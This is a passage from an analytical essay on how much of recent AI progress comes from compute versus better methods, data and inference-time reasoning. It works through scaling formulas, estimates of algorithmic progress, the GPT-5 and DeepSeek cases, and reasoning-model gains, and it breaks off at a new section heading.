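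The scoring explanation does not cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* earlier found turning points that remained under continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained from different random starting points can split into two distinct groups. The average over many such models could rise gradually with compute even though each model jumps.

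In judging the role of compute, it matters less whether jumps in ability are real than whether anyone could have predicted them from models trained with less compute. A sharp turn in a known method's curve is still a product of compute, but the curve gives little warning if nobody could have predicted the turn.

### Predicting benchmark scores from compute

Predictions of task scores have improved since 2022, though mostly over short distances. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted a direct formula for accuracy, Q:

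−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark, and Q is rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. The formula allows an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. When fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, it predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within 2 percentage points on average across twelve benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

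However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. It therefore predicts how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when a flat score will start to rise, which was the hard part of the emergence debate. A factor of 6.7 is also much smaller than the hundredfold increase in training compute between GPT generations.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores from scale to the probability that models give to the wrong options. A model may steadily raise the probability of the right answer and still choose wrongly if the probability of one wrong option rises faster. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few.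 A neural network trained on the histories of earlier models predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied what score developers can reach with a given amount of compute for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They used about 7,000 openly available models, including many that different teams had fine-tuned in different ways. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

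On four of the six benchmarks, the boundary fitted to one period still held in the next, with the share of models below it within 2 percentage points of the expected share. Higher scores on those benchmarks mostly required more compute. In mathematics, the boundary kept moving up, so models improved without more pre-training. The evidence for stability is limited because the comparison between periods ran only from mid-2024 to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues also compared periods only where their compute ranges overlapped, so the results provide little evidence about models trained with more compute than any before them.

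### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In a personal blog post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow disputes the common description of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released nearly two years after GPT-4, as a disappointment. The post finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as one would expect from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. It extrapolates from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so they show the effect of pre-training compute with little change in methods.

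By the capability scores that Ho and colleagues calculated, GPT-4.5 was ahead of schedule if compute is the only expected source of progress, but well behind if better methods are counted too. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gain of 0.49. At their average slope, ten times the compute should add 0.39. But methods had also been adding about 0.3 a year, so two years of ordinary progress should have brought the total gain to nearly 1.0. The shortfall doesn't show that pre-training had stopped working, because the rate of 0.3 comes from the best models of each period. Unlike GPT-4.5, all the record-setters after October 2024 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

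GPT-5 broke the pattern of every earlier generation. Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact amounts are uncertain. Staying on the old trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, 0.56 above GPT-4.5. They estimate that frontier models normally gain 0.55 a year, so GPT-5's lead equals about a year of normal progress.

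Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With new techniques for reasoning models, extra post-training let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. In its illustration, a model with $2 million of the new post-training and $20 million of pre-training matches one that cost $202 million under the old approach. A single curve against total training compute cannot describe both models, because an operation used for post-training now improved performance far more than one used for pre-training.

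In this case, adjusting for compute makes the jump larger. The best previous score on the same scale was 2.51, shared by OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 raised that record by only 0.14, or about three months of normal progress, so its raw gain was not unusual. But a prediction based only on GPT-4.5's score and the training compute of both models would have put GPT-5 slightly below GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 apparently used less training compute than Grok 4 as well, since Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training cost at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5's to have been slightly lower. The size of the difference is much less certain. If GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, the average slope would put it 0.27 below Grok 4. It was 0.14 above, so its advantage at equal compute would be 0.41, or more than a year of progress in methods.

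In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3, used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 was an extreme case of this pattern. The largest training runs grew fivefold a year over the same period, but they did not always produce the best models. The score rose by 0.91 between GPT-4 and o3, and at the average slope a threefold increase in compute explains at most 0.18 of that, or about a fifth. This share depends heavily on the slope, which differs by more than half between Llama generations, but even with the steepest slope, compute explains less than a quarter of the gain. The MIT paper on "secret sauce" attributes a much larger share, 80 to 90 per cent, to compute, but that figure describes differences among a set of advanced models, not the progress from GPT-4 to o3.

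### Which compute to count, and the models of 2026

These comparisons count only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A developer may also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and it's unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the small one. OpenAI Five's abandoned runs raised the same problem of what to count, but post-training makes it more serious because much of the work goes into finding techniques that then need little compute to apply.

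For open models, researchers can often calculate pre-training compute from published figures, using Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token. Zhang and colleagues could therefore include open models released up to March 2026. Compute is harder to estimate for closed models, as was already the case with GPT-4. Epoch AI's September 2025 analysis stops at GPT-5 and forecasts only that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

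A forecast of this kind cannot place the closed frontier models of 2026 on a curve, because there is no credible estimate of how much compute each one used or how its developer divided it between pre-training and post-training. Their recent jumps in raw score could come from a large increase in compute, better methods or a mixture of the two.

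## How much better language models get at fixed training compute

GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so OpenAI's methods must have improved between the two. One pair of models isn't enough to tell how fast methods improve in general. Some researchers estimate that rate by fitting formulas to the results of past models, while others retrain old designs alongside new ones. Their estimates for language models range from almost no improvement to more than a hundredfold a year, partly because most of the researchers treat the gain from a new method as a single number.

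### A gain that depends on compute

A new method with a compute-equivalent gain of f(C) needs C/f(C) compute to match an old method trained with compute C. Quoting one number for the gain assumes f(C) is the same for every C.

Whether f(C) is constant depends on the two scaling curves. Let the loss above its floor be A/C^a for the old method and B/C^b for the new one. Setting the losses equal and solving for the gain gives

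f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a equals b, the gain is the same at every level of compute. On logarithmic axes, the new method's curve is then the old curve shifted left by a fixed distance. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. With those values, the Transformer's gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

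The size of a quoted gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. On the same fitted curves, a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP while using a few hundred times less compute, but an LSTM would need a few thousand times more compute to match a Transformer trained with that amount. The second figure is larger because the comparison is at a higher level of performance, where the compute gap between the two designs is wider.

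The measured fall in compute at a fixed level of performance also depends on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that the compute required for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84 per cent and every 0.67 months at 88 per cent. The slowest rate is a threefold fall each year, and the fastest is about 250,000-fold. The fastest is probably mostly noise, because few models had come close to 88 per cent, but the two more plausible rates also differ.

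### Estimates from past models

Later work on language models usually starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank. They then took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

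L = E + A / (N e^(n(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D e^(d(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d even if physical compute stays fixed. The fitted rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

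The same study gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, which later papers often quote for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues (2024) call this a naive extrapolation, and it is very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, the central estimate of 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold, and 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold. The published total is higher than the central figure because it pools several versions of the formula, which together imply slightly faster progress.

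No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also warn that the formula cannot separate the effect of better training text from that of better algorithms, and that some innovations may work only at large scale. Even if the 22,000-fold figure is right, methods contributed less than hardware and spending, because physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

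Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. The formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods, but some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. A company with excellent methods might get good results with a modest dataset, while a weaker rival needs a huge one to match it. An analyst who can't see this difference in methods would conclude that extra data helps little and attribute too much of the improvement over time to better methods.

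Some evidence suggests that this happened. The exponent β, which measures how strongly loss responds to extra data, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The estimated yearly rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so the 2024 estimate could be about nine times too high.

This correction divides the yearly growth rate by nine, not the total, so the 22,000-fold gain over nine years becomes only threefold. That is hard to believe, because switching from LSTMs to Transformers alone gave a larger gain even in very small experiments. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

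Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. If the companies with the best methods also gather the most data, the formula attributes some of the benefit of methods to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, concedes that the objection is potentially devastating.

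Ho and colleagues (2025) reduced this bias in the Rosetta Stone paper by measuring the effect of compute within families of Llama models. The three families disagree, which accounts for much of the range of 1 to 50 around their estimate of sixfold a year:

| Family used to measure the effect of compute | Capability gained per unit of log compute (k) | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
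| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

They trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure less but found no strong reason to leave it out. The estimate also depends on which later models count as the frontier. The central estimate is sixfold a year when they follow the most capable models, but ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, when they follow the models with the best performance for their compute. All these figures assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, which they say they had too little data to test.

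Direct comparisons between models can give badly wrong estimates over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the yearly gain would be more than 200 million times. A comparison over a longer period is more believable. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on the MMLU exam. From this and other GPT models, it derives a gain of two to five times a year. The Epoch author's best guess is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

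### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues avoided hidden differences between developers by training the models themselves. They began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the network's internal values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
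| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler rule for updating the network | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of these factors. Reversing four changes made since 2017 all at once lost a factor of 1.33, while their separate effects predicted a loss of 3.55. With the switch from the LSTM included, all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7. This is probably because developers choose components that work together, so one old part in a modern network can do more harm than it did in its original setting.

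They couldn't test some other improvements well at this scale, so they took estimates from earlier papers. These were about twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network on each token, threefold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the improvements they tested, the total gain is about 76-fold, or 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain they wanted to explain.

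Their proposed explanation is that the gains are much larger at larger scale. They extended the measured curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 value on the trend line for notable models:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled as Kaplan and colleagues advised | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
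| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. The changes in the first two rows give larger gains at larger scale and together account for 88 per cent of the total. If this is right, most of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions came from developers using more and more compute to exploit two inventions.

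The 88 per cent share depends partly on which gains the total includes. The reconstruction excludes the estimates for datasets and tokenisation because they are so uncertain. Counting them as gains that don't depend on scale would raise the total to about 16,000 and lower the share to 74 per cent. The higher total is close to 22,000, but this is weak confirmation because Whitfill's objection also casts doubt on the 22,000.

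The extrapolation is a bigger weakness, because the LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP and the reconstruction extends their curve by five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction and held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't hold that loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in these tests, so their importance is better supported than the size of the total.

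Even 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is less than a twentieth of what GPT-3 used in 2020, so the reconstruction is weak evidence about the largest models. It also assumes that developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice until Chinchilla replaced it, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether their developers did. The experiments also did not vary the training data.

### Progress that depends on the baseline

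Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share one design, each larger and using more compute than the last.

The compute-equivalent gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because notable models' training compute has grown about fourfold a year and the LSTM falls further behind at each larger budget. Their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so yearly progress against that baseline is zero. Both calculations are correct. A developer can use the 63 per cent rate to work out how much more compute an LSTM would have needed, but this year's method is no better than last year's at any fixed budget.

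This is a serious problem for effective compute, which multiplies physical compute by the gain over a fixed reference method. When the reference is an LSTM, extra physical compute raises effective compute both directly and by increasing the estimated gain. An analyst might then conclude that algorithms would have kept improving without more hardware, which matters for forecasts of AI systems that do AI research.

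*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. With T fixed, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become. The paper says Gundlach and colleagues showed conclusively that the usual formula, C = A × T, is wrong. Their experiments are good evidence against it at small scale, but "conclusively" is too strong for a result that depends on such a long extrapolation.

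### Better networks or better data

Language model architectures have changed less than the largest estimates of efficiency gains imply. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If methods had become ten times more efficient each year, they would have improved about a millionfold in that time, yet both models are Transformers with many similar parts. Gains that depend on scale could explain some of this mismatch, and better training data could explain more.

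Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement came from better data, though he also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. According to Epoch AI's summary, his evidence includes the move from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and the large sums that developers pay for data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

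They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. Their yearly figures suggest more overlap. Data alone improved efficiency 1.51-fold a year and recipes alone 1.24-fold. If the gains were independent, together they would give about 1.87-fold a year, but the measured figure was 1.57-fold. Over six years, the measured rate gives about a 15-fold gain, only slightly more than from data alone and about a third of the 44-fold gain expected from independent improvements.

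These results fit better with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they first appear to. Both teams found that changes to the Transformer since its early years give modest gains at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on text from a single dataset, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Patel and Han did not test LSTMs, so their comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which contributed most to the 3,360-fold total.

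The 12-fold figure may not hold for large models. Patel and Han think small models benefit more from carefully selected training text because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Large models have room for more of the poor text, and developers who filter too strictly would have to repeat the same text many times. Small experiments may also miss much of the value of better network designs, which may come from preventing failures in very large training runs.

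The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The Pile did worse than an older collection of web pages, even though it includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so much of its extra variety probably didn't help. Programming tests could have ranked the collections differently.

Still, models such as GPT-5 continued to improve in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. Epoch AI considers better data the more likely cause, though better data could itself help more at larger scale.

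### DeepSeek's low training cost

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The models looked like a leap because they were so cheap, though their raw performance was not far ahead of existing systems. This was roughly the reverse of AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui. Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever Reach* describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 on important benchmarks at about a twenty-seventh of the cost. On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost about $600 billion in market value as people concluded that a small company had matched billion-dollar models for a few million dollars.

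Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, disputed this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025), arguing that V3 was an expected point on an existing trend. He wrote that it came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that the cost of reaching a given capability had been falling about fourfold a year. In a passage quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he reasoned that a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less to train. Since V3 was worse by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, he concluded that a cost eight times lower would have been normal.

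His figures allow a rough check. The widely reported cost of V3 was about $6 million, and Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. If "a few" means three to five, V3 was five to eight times cheaper. The expected saving, including his factor of two for V3's lower performance, depends on the assumed rate of progress:

| Source of the yearly rate | Yearly fall in compute or cost | Expected saving after 9 to 12 months |
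|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 3.5 to 4.2 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 4.6 to 6 times |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 5.7 to 8 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 7.7 to 12 times |

At Amodei's rate, V3 was close to the trend. At the slowest rate it was up to 2.3 times cheaper than expected, equivalent to about a year of progress, and at the fastest it was no better than expected. The American model in the comparison didn't cost billions, which is the main reason none of these rates supports the claim that a company matched billion-dollar models for a few million.

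This check relies heavily on claims by Amodei, a competitor of V3's developer. He gave no exact cost for his own model, and the factor of two was his judgement. Without that factor, V3's cost would be as low as about a third of what his trend predicted. The comparison also uses dollars, so savings from cheaper chips or electricity could be mistaken for better methods.

Amodei's argument works less well for R1. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that Amodei had ignored R1-Zero, a related model whose reasoning DeepSeek had developed through reinforcement learning. The people behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero more important than R1. A trend based on the cost of earlier models can't show whether this use of reinforcement learning was new, and outsiders didn't know how much of the technique other laboratories had already worked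 out.

Some of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency could also have come from distilling other companies' models, because the usual count excludes the compute used to train those models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability with about 3 per cent of the training compute. It thinks DeepSeek's rapid progress towards o1 is less puzzling if methods improve several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. To the extent that it did, R1's low training cost overstates how much methods improved.

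## Reasoning models and the compute spent on each answer

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024. Its long chains of reasoning take far more compute per question than earlier language models used, and an adjustment for training compute alone does not account for this. *Scaling inference* reports that o1's successor, o3, scored 88 per cent when OpenAI ran it on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, while the average paid online worker scores 75. The run cost about $3,000 per puzzle. A score like this is incomplete without its compute budget, because o3 does worse with less compute and an older model might do better with more.

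### How extra computation improves an answer

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a chain of reasoning thirty times as long takes at least thirty times as much compute. The extra tokens let the model work out intermediate results and build on them, or detect a mistake and try another approach.

Developers can also have a model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

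1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts give a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, 100 give 63 per cent and 300 give 95 per cent. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the correct one, such as a program that checks proofs. Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer, but that fails whenever the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

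In search, the system spends compute comparing several possible next steps and extending the most promising ones, as AlphaGo did with its moves. It therefore needs a good way to judge unfinished solutions.

OpenAI presented o1 with a chart in which scores rose steadily with the logarithm of inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such a chart can't show whether the gains come from skilful reasoning or brute force. When a model simply makes repeated attempts, each with a small chance of success, its overall success rate rises from 20 to 80 per cent as the number of attempts grows about sevenfold, however small that chance is. A mixture of easy and hard problems spreads that rise over a wider range of compute, and the result can look much like o1's curve.

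### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search extra training can replace. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The trained networks played on a 9×9 board with search trees of between 1 and 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search compute needed for the same Elo rating by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of one position per move.

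Jones was surprised that these two factors were so close, having expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

This exchange rate also determines how to reach a given strength with the least total compute. If T is the compute for training and I is the total inference compute over the system's life, then at fixed strength I is inversely proportional to T^1.18. Total compute is lowest when I is about 0.85 T, so a developer should use nearly as much compute for inference as for training. A system that will answer only a few questions should get less training and more search per question. According to *Scaling inference*, Epoch AI similarly concluded that leading language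 model developers will probably use comparable amounts of compute for training and inference.

The rate of 15 to 10 may not hold for language models, because Jones's largest training runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of what GPT-3's training used, and Hex has simple rules and a clear winner.

### Does the jump to reasoning models survive adjustment?

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the jump. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models against pre-training compute, then used it to calculate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much as it had. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, this multiple,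 called the compute-equivalent gain, ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

The reasoning models probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute than their predecessors, so nearly all of the jump in performance remains after adjusting for training compute.

Inference compute explains much more of the gain. Ho and Berg treat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Users can run it with or without extended thinking, so the two effects can be estimated separately. Without extended thinking, it wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. The two steps contributed about equally to the gain, or roughly a factor of three each if the total gain is tenfold.

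A developer could in principle have got the same tenfold gain from more pre-training. Under the Chinchilla rule, the resulting model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token would take 3.2 times as much compute. Extended thinking instead multiplied the number of tokens by 20 to 60. This avoided a very large training run, but each answer took about 6 to 19 times as much compute as it would have with the larger model.

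By these figures, Claude needed roughly 10 to 20 times as many tokens to gain what three times as much pre-training would have given, whereas Jones's Hex programs would have needed only about four times as much search. The estimates behind this comparison are very uncertain. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and they ignored other improvements in pre-training, which could make their estimate of the gain too low. The gain also varied by task. Scores on about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on a test of working out where a photograph was taken barely improved.

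Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, attributes a larger share of the improvement to inference. On MATH level 5, a set of school competition problems, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points when the length of the reasoning stayed the same. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. Ord therefore attributes 82 per cent of the improvement on MATH level 5 to inference, compared with 63 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 92 per cent on a third benchmark.

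The analyses disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. Ho and Berg credit reasoning training with everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained without extended thinking, although the model was already writing 2 to 3 times as many tokens. Ord compares the models at equal output length, so he attributes the gain from those extra tokens to inference. Ord also measures the shares in percentage points, while Ho and Berg use the logarithm of equivalent compute.

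Both splits also depend on which change is added first, as the split between hardware and software did in chess. Ord adds the training first and gives it 6 of the 34 points. But the training also taught the model to use such long chains. If the untrained model would have gained nothing from thirty times as many tokens, an analyst who added the tokens first would credit all 34 points to training. The untrained model's score with that many tokens would show how much of the other 28 points needed both changes, but neither analysis reports it.

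It also matters whether the newer model costs more on the same task or takes on bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that only the first should count as inference scaling, and proposes measuring AI cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. Suppose one model costs $5 on a job for which a person would charge $100, and its successor costs $50 on a job for which a person would charge $1,000. Inference spending has risen tenfold, but both models cost 5 per cent of the human price. An adjustment that counted the whole tenfold increase against the newer model would understate real progress.

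### The returns to reinforcement learning

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, getting from 20 to 80 per cent through training alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. In a later chart covering both o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent with a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, which fits this estimate.

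Developers could accept such poor returns because they initially used very little compute for reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, if reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were already equal for Grok 4 in July 2025.

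Ord concludes that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation, meaning a hundredfold increase in pre-training. This assumes that a hundredfold increase in training is worth a thousandfold increase in inference, for which Ord cites both Jones and Epoch AI. But Jones measured a rate of 15-fold for each tenfold increase in training, which gives only 225-fold. With that figure, reinforcement learning would have to grow about 50,000-fold, which is still unaffordable from Grok 4's starting point. Better training methods could make the approach affordable, because Ord's slopes describe only the methods that OpenAI used for o1 and o3.

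### A jump followed by a faster trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend line on four measures of capability, judging each line by how well it predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On any one measure, several accelerating curves fitted about as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

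These raw series aren't adjusted for the compute used on each answer. The one-off jump is to be expected when developers first release models that can use thirty times as many tokens. The faster trend needs a cause that keeps growing. If Ord is right, some of it came from expanding reinforcement learning while that still took little compute, and that source will run out. Better methods could also explain the faster trend. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of longer reasoning from those of heavier reinforcement learning, because the two arrived within a few months of each other.

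The fourth measure, from the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, but it doesn't limit how long the model reasons before each submission, so the result is only weak evidence that the speed-up disappears when resources are limited. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically.

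Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, adjusted for cost more directly. They combined benchmark results with the token prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimated how fast scores would have risen if the cost of running each benchmark had stayed the same. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, holding cost fixed cut the rate of progress by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by only about 15 per cent on AIME.

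Ord's analysis gives nearly the opposite ranking, with inference accounting for a smaller share of the gain on GPQA Diamond than on the MATH problems. Ord counts tokens across a single step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, while Gundlach and colleagues track dollars across many models. Token prices were falling, so a model could write more tokens for the same money in 2025, and the dollar-based method doesn't count those additional tokens as extra spending. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without directly making answers more expensive. Their GPQA result is less secure for record-setting models alone, since there were only seven and controlling for cost made no difference to their rate of progress.

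The improvement from reasoning models therefore remains after adjusting for training compute, but it is much smaller when models use the same number of tokens per answer. The remaining improvement is still a real advance in methods, and the gain from longer answers is also partly due to the training, which made long reasoning worthwhile.

### Two Erdős problems or five

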